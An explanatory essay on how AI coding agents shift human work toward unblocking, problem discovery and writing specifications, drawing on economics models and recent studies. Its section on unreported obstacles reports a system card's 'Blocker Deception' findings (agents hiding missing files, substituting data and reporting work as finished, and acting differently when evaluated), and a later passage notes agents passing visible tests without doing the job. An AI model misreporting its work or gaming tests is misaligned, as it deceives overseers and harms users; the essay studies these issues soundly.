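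The number of people needed is at least A × c / T, where A is the number of agents at work. With the original figures, 120 agents need ten people. If stalls become half as frequent, ten people can support 240 agents, so a company that expands to 480 agents needs twenty people and one that expands to 180 needs seven or eight. Demand for unblocking grows or shrinks depending on whether the number of agents rises faster or slower than the number each person can support.

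A longer time between stalls may not raise the limit much. If agents learn to get past the easy stalls, those that remain may each take twenty minutes to resolve, which would bring the limit back to twelve. Faster agents also reach their next stall sooner, so an agent that stalls half as often per task but works twice as fast needs help just as often per hour.

Among Anthropic staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Total interventions would still have risen if sessions grew by more than 64%. Claude Code's overall user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. If sessions also doubled and interventions per session fell by the same proportion as at Anthropic, people would have intervened 22% more often in total.

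Most people were still far from running a dozen agents for hours. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes by January, up from less than 25 in October.

### Passing exceptions up

Economists studied the same problem in human teams long before coding agents existed. *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Garicano, 2000) explains why firms have layers. Workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the exceptions to specialists. Teaching every worker to solve the rare problems would be wasteful, because each would seldom use that knowledge, while a specialist can use it for a whole team. Workers also don't have to find out who knows what, since they can pass anything unfamiliar to the layer above.

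In a simple version, workers solve a share z of their problems, and a question takes up a fraction h of the time a worker spends on a problem. One specialist can then support

n = 1 / (h(1 − z))

workers. If a task takes an agent an hour, it completes half of its tasks alone, and help takes ten minutes, then z is 0.5, h is one sixth and n is 12, the same as before. When AI does the routine work, this model favours the people above it, because their rare knowledge supports more production as z rises. When AI handles exceptions too, people keep a place only if they can solve problems that still defeat the AI.

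Ide and Talamàs extend this approach in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023). AI agents in their model all have the same knowledge, and firms can use them as workers below a human specialist or as specialists above human workers. To see what this implies for pay, suppose agents are so plentiful that some work without any help. Renting an agent then costs what it can produce alone, which is z. A person who can solve a share s of all problems raises each agent's output from z to s, and earns

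n(s − z) = (s − z) / (h(1 − z))

The table applies this formula with help still taking ten minutes. Earnings are per hour, in units of the value of one solved problem.

| Share agents solve alone (%) | Agents per person | Earnings if the person can solve 80% | Earnings if 90% | Earnings if 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 6 |
| 75 | 24 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 6 |
| 80 | 30 | 0 | 3.0 | 6 |

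At first, agents make unblocking very well paid. Someone who can solve 80% of problems would earn 0.8 working alone but 3.6 with twelve agents that can solve 50%. When the agents improve to 75%, the person's team doubles and their earnings fall by two-thirds. They still answer six questions an hour, but they solve fewer because the better agents pass them only harder problems. The person can solve 60% of the problems they get from the weaker agents and 20% of those from the better ones.

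Once agents can solve 80% of problems, somebody who can also solve 80% alone has nothing to add and is better off working without them, producing 0.8 an hour. People who know less can gain by asking the AI for help. After paying for the agent's time, somebody who can solve 20% of problems alone would produce about 0.69 an hour, and somebody who can solve 50% would produce about 0.73. The difference in knowledge between these two was worth 0.3 an hour before and is now worth 0.04.

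These results assume that everyone's knowledge can be ranked on one scale, so that whoever can solve the harder problems can also solve all the easier ones. That assumption doesn't describe the receptionist and the agent well. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops it and gives each problem two dimensions, both of which the solver must be able to handle. In this model, people and AI together can solve problems that neither could solve alone.

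Suppose the two dimensions are technical knowledge and knowledge of the organisation. An agent can handle the technical side of 90% of problems but the organisational side of only 30%, while a clinic receptionist can handle 40% and 90%. If the two sides are unrelated, the agent alone solves 27% of problems and the receptionist alone solves 36%. If they pool what they know, they solve 81%, so the receptionist adds 54 percentage points. That contribution rises to 60 points if the agent's technical knowledge becomes perfect. It falls to 27 if the agent's organisational knowledge improves to 60% instead, because somebody wrote down the clinic's unwritten rules. The receptionist's knowledge therefore becomes more valuable as the agent gets better at coding, but less valuable as more of it is written down.

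Agents can also get stuck because they lack authority, which none of these models covers. However much an agent knows about the clinic, it can't approve same-day changes until the manager allows it to. The manager could prevent many of these stalls at once, for example by letting the agent make any decision that costs less than $50. How many remain depends more on how much authority a company is willing to delegate than on its agents' abilities.

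### Obstacles that agents don't report

Agents don't always stop or ask when they meet an obstacle. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they behave as intended, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI found that adding instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem in a section called "Blocker Deception".

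The rate could be different in real work than in tests, because GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects such evaluations to become more misleading over time.

When an agent works around an obstacle without reporting it, someone may have to debug the result later. Suppose the clinic's agent needs a file listing the days when the clinic is closed, and the file is missing. If the agent reports this, the receptionist can send the list in a few minutes. If it uses the national public holidays instead and reports that the work is finished, nobody notices the problem until a patient arrives on the doctors' training day and finds the door locked. An engineer who doesn't know the file was missing then has to work out why the page offered that day, find the substituted list, and look for other patients booked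 on days when the clinic is closed. Knowing the task may help, since experts in Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions rescued more of the sessions that hit trouble.

Even a few unreported stalls can take up much of a person's time. If one stall in ten goes unreported and the resulting fault takes two hours to trace, the average stall takes 21 minutes of the person's time instead of ten. One person can then support fewer than six agents instead of twelve. If better instructions cut the unreported share to one in fifty, one person can support almost ten.

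Agents that don't report obstacles also look more independent than they are, because a company that counts only requests for help will see fewer of them. At Anthropic, success on hard tasks rose as interventions fell, which suggests that Claude was getting past more obstacles, not just failing to report them. A company that doesn't also track faults after release can't tell whether its agents are overcoming obstacles or leaving them unreported.

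## Finding problems worth solving

An agent that never gets stuck can still build something of little use. Suppose the clinic had skipped the phone calls to patients and just improved its reminders. An agent writes a program that sends each message in the patient's own language, at the hour when that patient usually reads texts, without duplicates, and the program passes all its tests. But patients forget only 40 of the 200 appointments they miss each month, so even perfect reminders can't prevent more than 40 missed appointments. Patients miss another 120 because they wanted to reschedule and couldn't get through. A clumsy web page that let them move half of those appointments would prevent 60.

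The clinic could work on reminders for months without noticing the mistake. It might try five wordings, find that one works better than the rest, and see missed appointments fall a little.

### How people find a problem

Interviews are a common way to start looking for problems. If patients at a clinic are asked whether they would like appointment reminders, most will probably say yes, because agreeing takes no effort. If they are asked to describe the last appointment they missed, they are more likely to mention waiting on hold for twenty minutes. Observation adds things that patients can't report, such as a receptionist checking in a queue of people on a Monday morning while the phone rings. The phone system's records show how many callers hang up, but not what they wanted.

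The clinic can also try a remedy before building it. For one week, it could tell a hundred patients that they can move an appointment by replying to a text, and have a receptionist make the changes by hand. If hardly anyone replies, the clinic has lost a few hours. If many do, it can build the page and run an A/B test, giving the page to a random half of patients.

Someone still has to interpret what customers say. *Transforming the Voice of the Customer* (Timoshenko, Mao and Hauser, 2025) describes how professional analysts separate a need from an opinion or a proposed solution. One customer complained that a new toothbrush no longer had a 30-second timer. The analyst recorded the need as knowing how long to spend on each step of oral care, which a manufacturer could meet in other ways. Individual analysts also miss needs; in a 1993 study, a typical analyst found only 54% of those the whole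 group identified.

Coding agents make prototypes and tests quicker to build, but the clinic still has to wait for patients to keep or miss their appointments. A common rule of thumb for the number of appointments needed in each half of a test is

n = 16p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the average share of appointments missed and d is the difference the test should be able to detect. Suppose the clinic has 2,000 appointments a month, of which patients miss 10%. Perfect reminders would cut that to 8%, and detecting the change would take about 3,300 appointments in each half, or more than three months. The clumsy page would cut it to 7%, which takes about 1,400 in each half, or six weeks. A team that finds a bigger problem therefore also learns sooner whether it has solved it.

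Many tested ideas fail. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, August 2026) describes 67 past marketing tests from a large e-commerce service. The company decided to launch about a third of the changes, judged another third harmful and found the results for the rest inconclusive. The tests form a benchmark rather than a full record of what the company tried, and they covered new text, images and layouts for an existing shop. The failure rate for entirely new products could be very different.

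### The case that discovery gains most

Andrew Ng (2025), a computer scientist who founded the online school DeepLearning.AI, writes in *How to Get Through the Product Management Bottleneck* that deciding what to build is the new bottleneck. He compares it to writer's block, which he says became a problem once typewriters made the writing itself easier. He increasingly values product managers who understand users well enough to decide as fast as agents can code, and to be right much of the time.

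Ng gives the example of a team that couldn't agree which of four features users would prefer. The team surveyed about 1,000 users, and the results contradicted his instinct. He argues against simply building the winner, because surveys can be flawed and waiting for them slows every decision. He would rather learn about users from the results and apply that to many later decisions.

The example does more to show that such decisions are hard than that good instincts can speed them up. An experienced person guessed wrong about his own team's users and found out only because the team stopped to ask. Ng doesn't report how often fast decisions turn out to be right. He also exempts systems that make huge numbers of small decisions, such as which ad to show, because people can't review them all.

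In *AI-Native Software Development Needs Generalists*, Ng reports that some teams have moved from about eight engineers per product manager to as few as one. A team can reach that ratio by hiring product managers or by losing engineers, so the change doesn't necessarily mean more work for product managers. Ng adds that even two people lose time explaining things to each other, and that the fastest teams he sees have engineers who make product decisions themselves. Finding problems worth solving could therefore become a more valuable skill without creating many jobs for people who do only that. Choosing features faster also doesn't help when another step is the bottleneck, as in Ng's example of a legal department that needs a week to review what a team built in a day.

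The developer Laurie Voss (2026), in *We are all Product Engineers now*, goes further and expects agents to take over reviewing, debugging, deploying and scaling software as well. If so, most of the skills that now surround coding will lose value too. That would leave deciding what to build, defining what counts as good, and making the product a pleasure to use, and Voss calls even these only "possibly safe". The forecast depends on Voss's explicit assumptions that nothing structural prevents agents from learning the rest of the engineering work, and that demand for software has no practical limit over the next ten years. Voss considers deciding what to build the most durable part of the job, partly because nobody seems to have given it to an agent. But market researchers have been giving AI parts of that work for some time.

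Osmani argues that problem discovery might resist automation because AI becomes good at anything with an answer key, and choosing what to build has none. Sales and controlled tests do eventually provide answers about product choices, but those answers are late, noisy, and limited to the options somebody tried. The clinic will learn whether its rescheduling page works, but not what would have happened if it had hired a second receptionist. A company with thousands of past tests has something close to an answer key for small changes to its website, but much less to go on when deciding which business to enter.

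### Two experiments with founders

In *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), Kim, Kim and Koning tested whether startups benefit from searching more widely for opportunities. Their experiment covered 515 fast-growing startups in a three-month online accelerator programme (Nielsen, *Redesigning Workflows for AI*). All received credits for AI services, access to leading models and technical training. A randomly chosen group also saw case studies of how companies built around AI had reorganised their work, teams and business models, which showed them how many parts of a company AI could change. The others attended workshops on general entrepreneurship instead (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*).

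The founders who saw the case studies found 44% more uses for AI than the other founders, mostly in product development and strategy. Their companies completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They wanted 39.5% less outside capital but about the same amount of labour. One startup without technical staff built a system that checked compliance and priced bids, and went from no revenue to $40,000 and four customers in ten weeks.

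Revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of companies, so the average is a poor guide to a typical startup's gain. If one company in ten increased its revenue tenfold and the other nine stayed the same, average revenue would also be 1.9 times as high. The programme was short, too, and early revenue may not last.

Finding uses for AI inside a company is also related to product discovery but distinct from it. A founder who realises that AI can price bids has found a new use for a tool in an existing business. The clinic's product manager started by asking what patients lacked, without assuming a particular remedy. The two overlap when the new use leads to a new product, as may have happened at some of these startups.

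Searching more widely helped these companies, but the skill may not earn anyone a premium for long, because case studies were enough to teach it.

An older experiment suggests that choosing well among ideas is harder to pass on. In 2023, Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 small-business owners in Kenya for *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024). They gave a random group a GPT-4-based assistant to consult through WhatsApp and the rest standard business guides. On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on revenue and profits. But with the assistant, owners whose businesses had been performing above the median gained about 15%, while those below it did about 8% worse.

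The two groups asked similar questions, received similar advice and were about as likely to act on it, but they chose differently from their nearly two dozen suggestions. The weaker performers tended to pick generic ones, such as cutting prices and advertising more, while the stronger performers found specific changes that suited their businesses, such as another source of power during blackouts or a car-wash detergent that customers wanted.

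This is the opposite of what happened in call centres, where less experienced workers gained most, and it fits the idea that tools raise the value of judging opportunities well. But GPT-4 is long out of date. A current model might gather enough detail about each business to discard its own bad suggestions, which would help the weaker owners more than the stronger ones.

### Choosing within a goal and choosing the goal

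When the clinic picks the best of five reminders, it has already decided what to improve. Realising that reminders are the wrong product is a different task. *Artificial Intelligence, Lean Startup Method, and Product Innovations* (Wu and Wang, 2025) reports a similar division among 1,800 Chinese startups between 2011 and 2020. AI used to look for new market opportunities was most useful for launching new products, and worked best in companies that also built prototypes. AI used to improve existing processes was most useful for releasing new versions, and worked best alongside controlled tests.

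Wu and Wang explain this by the knowledge each task requires. People need to know an industry well to ask the right questions about an unknown market, whereas skill in running controlled tests transfers easily between industries. Their data predate ChatGPT, but even then AI sometimes helped find the goal. The drinks company Genki Forest used it to analyse social media, learned that young people in China worried about sugar, and launched a successful sugar-free sparkling water.

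AI has since become very good at choosing how to pursue a given goal. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight AI research problems, each with a score to improve. Each model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate agent always did the coding. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

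Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it typically needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The uncertainty range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. A run with the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a run with an expert. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Product teams also spend much of their time deciding which change to try next, and this result suggests they can't count on keeping that part of the job.

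Jaffe and Sherburn note that their test leaves out the choice of which problems are worth solving. They did try a version of four tasks that didn't tell the model how the score worked, so it had to find its own way to measure progress. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. Models may therefore depend heavily on having a clear target, although a drop of this size on four tasks could be due to chance. The experts never tried the harder version, so they might have done worse on it too.

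Originality doesn't clearly separate people from AI in this test either. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model compare 540 of the AI's final submissions with the published literature, and it found no truly new component in any of them or in the experts' submissions. *rTaste* (2026) asked models to propose small experiments after reading a recent paper. Most proposals were sound, but most either tested the paper itself or extended it in ways many researchers would think of, and few opened a new direction. That study has no human baseline, so people given the same task might have been just as conventional.

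It is hard to tell who is good at choosing a direction. Anthropic built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, where the correct answer is the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with these answers only 77% of the time. If experts often disagree about which proposal is better, an employer will struggle to tell which applicant has good judgment, and may be reluctant to pay extra for it.

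A survey of scientists also raises doubt about whether good ideas are scarce. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) asked 637 scientists how AI had changed their work. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. The scientists came from online panels, which may overrepresent frequent AI users.

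These scientists seem to need more laboratory time, not more hypotheses. But a backlog can make it more valuable to choose well. Suppose a team has 36 ideas, of which 12 would work, and time to test only 12. If it picks at random, it will find four that work on average. If half its picks work, it will find six. If it could test all 36, it would find all 12 without having to choose. Skill at choosing is worth most when ideas are plentiful and tests are slow. Codreanu and colleagues also found a tilt towards safer questions, so the larger backlog may not contain many more important ideas.

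People also use AI to help find the goal. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. Scientists exploring research directions often asked ChatGPT to propose what to investigate. When they were working on a specific research question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. The study counts requests, so it doesn't establish how many of the AI's proposals turned into research. Still, scientists regularly ask AI for help with finding the goal, so it is hard to maintain that only people do this work.

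### Leaving customer research to AI

In software, the slow part of testing an idea is often waiting for users to respond. If AI could stand in for them, a team could test nearly all its ideas before release, and the ability to pick the right ones would lose much of its value.

AI can already do part of the analysts' work. Timoshenko and colleagues trained a small language model on 1,549 examples from past customer studies, each pairing a customer's words with the underlying need a professional had identified. They then tested it on reviews of wood stain, a product not in the training data. Three professional evaluators judged the statements without knowing whether each came from an analyst or a model. They accepted about 80% of the analysts' statements as genuine needs and a slightly larger share of the trained model's.

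The same model without this training did far worse. When a customer wrote about seeing which parts of the wood they had already covered, it produced "Easy to see coverage", which is too vague to help a designer. The model was small, and current ones may need less training. Even so, this is another case of AI learning to do experts' work from their records.

The trained model also processed all 14,341 sentences, whereas the analysts had read only 1,000 because reading them all would have cost too much. It found needs in all 30 of the groups into which analysts later sorted the results, compared with 24 for the original study. Timoshenko and colleagues expect analysts to move on to more valuable work, such as improving the products. That may well happen, but a company that employed five people to read reviews may not need five people for the new work.

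The evidence on simulated customers is more mixed. The best results come from ratings of familiar kinds of product. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) compared simulated customers with 57 surveys about ideas for personal care products, each with 150 to 400 participants. The simulated customers closely reproduced both the spread of people's answers and the ranking of the ideas. According to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), one model reached about 90% of the highest correlation possible, given that people don't always answer the same way twice.

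Results were weaker for design choices. In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026), simulated and real people agreed on the favourite design in only 53% of 78 tasks. The simulated people also spread their votes more evenly, so a design that real users clearly preferred could look like one of several acceptable options.

Simulations can also lead a company to target the wrong customers. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, told four models the age, sex, education and other characteristics of real survey participants and asked how those people would answer. The models did no better than a simple table of how people with those characteristics usually answer, and on some questions they did much worse. They also exaggerated the differences between groups. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in how much real Americans trusted banks,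 but as much as 67% in the simulated answers. A team that used the simulations to decide which group to target would have chosen the wrong one in 50% to 72% of cases. Larger models were no better in this respect. The questions concerned social attitudes and values, so the errors might be smaller for questions about products. More detailed descriptions of each person might also reduce them.

Hut and Masoero used much richer descriptions. For each of their 67 marketing tests, they simulated 1,000 customers, each modelled on a real participant in the original test. The simulation correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt in 70% of cases, but always predicting that the change would help would have been right 57% of the time. The real effects were so small that repeating a test on real customers would have given the same direction only 69% of the time. The simulation also tended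 to predict success, which may explain some of its score. When it had to predict whether the company would launch the change, reject it or find no clear result, it was right 41% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

They concluded that the simulation wasn't yet useful for launch decisions without calibration. For 16 of the tests, they corrected it using customers' behaviour from before the test, and the squared error in its predicted effect sizes fell by a factor of about 77. Other projects have reported more success at predicting the direction of a result, according to *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026). So companies with detailed customer records may soon be able to discard weak ideas before testing them on anyone. The clinic, with a few thousand patients and no history of tests, has little data to calibrate a simulation with.

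In all of these simulations, somebody had already written the questions or chosen the options, so the models never had to come up with a need that wasn't on the list. An agent with recordings of the clinic's phone calls might well find the rescheduling problem, much as the trained model found needs in reviews, but the patients who hung up left no recording. A model told to answer as a 60-year-old who missed an appointment has no information about the clinic's phone queue, so it would probably give a common reason, such as forgetting, and the clinic would go back to improving its reminders.

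## Specifying a problem so that an agent solves the right one

The clinic's product manager learned on the phone that patients need an easier way to move appointments, and she has to tell the agent this too. If she only asks it to "text patients so that fewer of them miss appointments", it will probably build reminders, because that is the usual reason for texting patients.

Besides the goal, the limits and what counts as done, a usable specification gives the reason for the goal. It also covers edge cases, which are unusual situations where the ordinary rule gives a bad result, and includes examples with actual people and times. Her one-line request could grow into this:

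| Part | What the product manager adds | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Patients can move an appointment without phoning, because most of those who miss one couldn't get through | The agent builds better reminders |
| Limit | The program reads appointment times but never medical notes | A text mentions the reason for a visit, and a colleague sees it on the patient's phone |
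| Limit | At most two messages per visit, and none after eight in the evening | A slot opens up at midnight and the program texts patients about it |
| Edge case | A moved appointment is still the same visit | The patient gets four messages instead of two |
| Edge case | Patients see only free times that are long enough for their visit | Somebody moves a 30-minute procedure into a 10-minute gap |
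| Edge case | The patient keeps the old time until the calendar confirms the new one | Two patients choose the same slot, and one ends up with no appointment |
| Example | Ms Lind has booked both her children for Friday under her own phone number. She gets messages for each child | The agent counts messages per phone number and leaves one child out |
| Test of completion | On a copy of last month's calendar, test patients can move appointments, and each old slot becomes free within a minute. Missed appointments then fall over a three-month trial | The agent stops when tests of its own choosing pass |

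A good agent would get some of this right without help. For instance, it would probably keep the old time until the calendar confirmed the new one, since booking systems usually work that way. The most useful lines to write cover cases where the agent's most likely guess is wrong, and choosing them takes some knowledge of both the clinic and the agent.

Much of the knowledge about the clinic is tacit, meaning that people use it but haven't written it down. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes a study in which Kumar and colleagues watched 19 developers use the code editor Cursor. The main barrier to using the agent well was its lack of tacit knowledge.

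### Why nobody writes a complete specification

Suppose five things can vary when a patient moves an appointment: whether the new time is on the same day, whether the doctor changes, whether the visit needs a longer slot, whether a message has already gone out, and whether two patients share a phone. That makes 2⁵, or 32, combinations, and ten such conditions would make 1,024. Most combinations don't need their own rule, but a complete specification has to determine what the program does in every one. Such a specification would be nearly as long as the program and would also need debugging.

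Ordinary language also makes mistakes in such a document hard to see. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued in *On the Foolishness of "Natural Language Programming"* (1978) that formal notation is useful because it rules out nonsense that people easily write in their own language. For example, the rule "at most two messages per appointment" looked clear until a patient moved an appointment.

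Practical specifications stay short by leaving most decisions open. The product manager doesn't care which file stores the message count, and she can judge the page's colour when she sees it.

Some requirements come up only after work has started. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations between clients and freelancers on the Upwork marketplace. On average, 69% of the requirements missing from a client's first request emerged in the first quarter of the conversation, and the other 31% came later. The records don't show when the freelancers began to build, so some of the later requirements may not have been prompted by seeing a first version.

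The clinic could easily have such a requirement. Once the page is running, the receptionist notices that patients move their appointments but the slots they give up stay empty, because nobody tells the people on the waiting list. No patient would have mentioned this in an interview about missed appointments.

In *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding*, Geng, Mulla and colleagues (2025) watched 19 students build a web application by describing it to Replit, a platform that hides the code by default. Most of the students' interactions were to test or debug the prototype. Students on an advanced software engineering course were much more likely than beginners to include relevant details about the application and its code in their prompts. The paper also cites a study of experienced developers, in which building this way often led to ideas beyond the original plan, but could also be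 so fast that developers committed to a poor plan before they realised.

### Directing an agent without seeing the code

If people increasingly direct agents in ordinary language, we might expect good writers to do it best. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026) compared the value of writing skill and computer science knowledge among 100 students in Zurich. All had taken an introductory computer science course, had used AI for programming before, and had an advanced level of English.

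Each student had three tasks: to reproduce a small application with an obvious purpose, to add features to such an application, and to reproduce an application whose labels gave no hint of its purpose. Students tried out a working sample, described what they wanted to an agent running Claude Sonnet 4, tested the result and asked for changes. They never saw any code. A grader then scored how well each application behaved, without knowing who had made it.

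The students also took a 12-question computer science test and a test of general reasoning, and wrote a 300- to 450-word essay explaining a technical concept to a non-expert. The table shows how the test and the essay related to students' average score on the three tasks.

| Measure | Correlation with task score | Correlation after controlling for general reasoning | Unique variance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
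| Computer science test | 0.39 | 0.28 | 12.5 |
| Essay | 0.29 | 0.19 | 5.9 |

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in scores that a measure accounts for by itself, which is about 15% for the computer science test and 8% for the essay. Together they account for 20.8%, leaving nearly four-fifths of the variation unexplained. A measure's unique variance is the share it adds when the other measure is already in the calculation. By that standard, computer science knowledge predicted success about twice as well as writing did.

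Which of the two skills is more strongly linked to performance is also less certain than these figures suggest. When both are analyzed together, a student one standard deviation better at computer science scores 0.36 standard deviations higher on the tasks, compared with 0.24 for writing. The 95% ranges overlap a great deal (0.18 to 0.54 and 0.06 to 0.43), so a larger study could find no difference. The link with writing is no longer statistically significant after controlling for general reasoning, which leaves open whether writing has no effect of its own or one as large as that of computer science.

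The students couldn't read the code, so if computer science helped them, it must have done so in some other way. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that it may teach people to break a problem into parts or give them better vocabulary for their prompts. Earlier work they cite by Lucchetti and colleagues gives some reason to doubt the vocabulary explanation, because the information in beginners' prompts predicted success better than the technical vocabulary did.

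Prompt quality was the best predictor of task scores, with a correlation of 0.48. An expert graded the prompts for coherence, suitable complexity and clear instructions, without seeing the essays or the finished applications. Prompt quality also accounted statistically for about half of the link between essay writing and success. However, the expert graded each student's whole series of prompts for a task, and a student whose first prompt worked had less need to write confused follow-ups. Success may therefore have raised the grades as well as resulted from better prompts.

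Practice with AI didn't seem to be enough to do well on the tasks. Students who said they used language models more often did slightly worse (a correlation of −0.26), perhaps because weaker writers rely on AI more.

The results give employers a modest reason to value technical knowledge even in people who will never read code, and a stronger reason to ask applicants for a sample specification. But the participants were students working on small graphical applications under strict time limits, which is unlike most software jobs. They also had a finished application to copy, so they had to describe what it did without deciding what it should do. The clinic's product manager has no such sample. The most valuable lines in her specification came from patients and the receptionist, and neither the essay nor the computer science test measures the ability to get such information from people.

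### Do experienced developers specify better?

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied professional developers after Cursor released its agent in November 2024. According to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, the data covered 1,000 organisations and 86,665 developers. For the best-known result, Sarkar compared only 24 organisations that had access to Cursor with eight that didn't, and found that weekly merges rose 39% after the agent became the default way to generate code. The share of code that teams later withdrew did not change significantly over six months.

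With only eight organisations for comparison, one unusual company could affect the estimate. Merged pull requests also aren't finished products, and Demirer and colleagues found that the gains shrink between code and release. Cursor's president, Oskar Schulz, wrote that there is not yet a single definitive measure of AI's economic impact on software engineering, according to LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025).

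More experienced developers accepted the agent's code more often. An additional 6.6 years of experience (one standard deviation) was associated with a 6% higher acceptance rate, after controlling for role, sector and seniority. With autocomplete, however, less experienced people are more likely to accept suggestions. Experienced developers were also more likely to ask the agent for a plan before any code, and people who planned first had higher acceptance rates. Sarkar interprets this to mean that agents move the work from typing code to instructing and evaluating.

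Planning first probably explains only a small part of the difference. Developers with the additional 6.6 years of experience were just 1.6 percentage points more likely to begin with a plan. If developers accept half of the agent's code, a 6% higher rate is a difference of three percentage points. Planning could account for at most 1.6 of those points, even if a plan turned certain rejection into certain acceptance. Experienced developers may plan in their heads and write better instructions as a result, which a count of planning messages would miss. They may also know the code better or give the agent more suitable tasks.

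Another weakness of the acceptance rate is that people can accept bad code. Designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did. They might have written clearer requests or asked for simpler things, but they might also have been less able to see what was wrong with the code.

Other research suggests that specifying is at least part of what experienced people do differently. Feng and Yun (2026) found that experienced developers keep control by delegating in detail, while novices waver between relying on AI too much and avoiding it. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, which combines 13 observations with a survey of 99 experienced developers, reports that they plan before implementing and check everything the agent produces. Planning and checking could each improve the result, so these studies can't separate the effect of good specification from that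 of good checking.

A cleaner test would have one group write the specifications, give them all to the same agent, and have another group judge the results. *Agentic Interactions* did something similar for negotiation. People wrote instructions for agents that bought and sold on their behalf, and the researchers matched the agents with many opponents. Who had written the instructions affected the outcome as much as, and often more than, the information or code the agents shared. Whether the same is true of building software is unknown, but the experiment shows that a capable agent doesn't necessarily even out the differences between the people who instruct it.

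### When the specification replaces the code

In specification-driven development, people maintain the specification, and agents turn it into a plan, tests and code. If the clinic decides to allow same-day changes, the product manager edits the specification, and an agent updates or rebuilds the program. She reviews a few pages of requirements instead of thousands of lines of code.

StrongDM, a company that makes access-control software, has a rule that people neither write nor review code, so all checking has to come from running the software. At the clinic, an agent could play a few hundred patients who move appointments, change their minds and choose slots that have just been taken, while a separate program compares the calendar and messages with the specification.

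The tests then need as much care as a human reviewer would have given the code. If the agent that writes the program can see them, it may produce something that passes without doing the job. Li and colleagues hid the tests from the agents in the benchmark they built from the Upwork jobs. For each task, they also prepared two correct programs that worked differently and a deliberately faulty one that broke a requirement. The tests accepted both correct programs and rejected the faulty one. A company could do the same, but it would have to build several versions of a program before trusting the tests for it.

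Hidden tests can't catch a mistake they share with the specification. If the specification limits messages per appointment and doesn't mention moved appointments, a test based on it will accept four messages to a patient who has moved one appointment. People can therefore still verify only a limited amount, and they now have to verify the specification.

Rebuilding the program also carries a risk, because the new version could meet every requirement in the specification and still drop something patients have got used to, such as being able to reply "no" to a message instead of opening the link. To prevent this, the clinic has to keep updating the specification with behaviour that people turn out to depend on, which brings the specification closer in length to the program.

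### What agents do when information is missing

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much each part of a specification matters. They started with 48 fully described tasks, such as setting permissions on folders or writing a report from an access log. Then they made the goal, the context (the inputs and other facts the agent needs) or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version, each in four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. The benchmark graded every attempt against the original task, including restrictions the agent hadn't seen.

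| Information | Finished the task (%) | Finished without breaking a constraint (%) | Estimate if people had answered the agent's questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

Agents usually failed to finish when they lacked a goal or the necessary context, so the person at least knows something is wrong. When only the constraints were missing, they finished as often as before but broke a rule every time. At the clinic, this would be a rescheduling page that works but also reads everyone's medical notes.

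The zero is partly a result of the study's design, because Huang and colleagues included tools that broke the rules, and an agent that didn't know a rule could follow it only through luck or caution. When constraints were ambiguous rather than missing, 33.7% of runs succeeded, so a roughly worded limit is much better than none.

The agents received no replies to their questions. For the last column, Huang and colleagues took the runs in which an agent had asked something and substituted its results on the fully described task. This may overstate the benefit of asking, because a real answer might not supply everything that is missing. Even so, hardly any more of the runs with missing constraints would have succeeded, because agents seldom detected that anything was missing. Agents asked questions in an average of 26.6% of runs in one harness and between 8.5% and 10.7% in the other three, so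 it may be easy to get them to ask somewhat more often.

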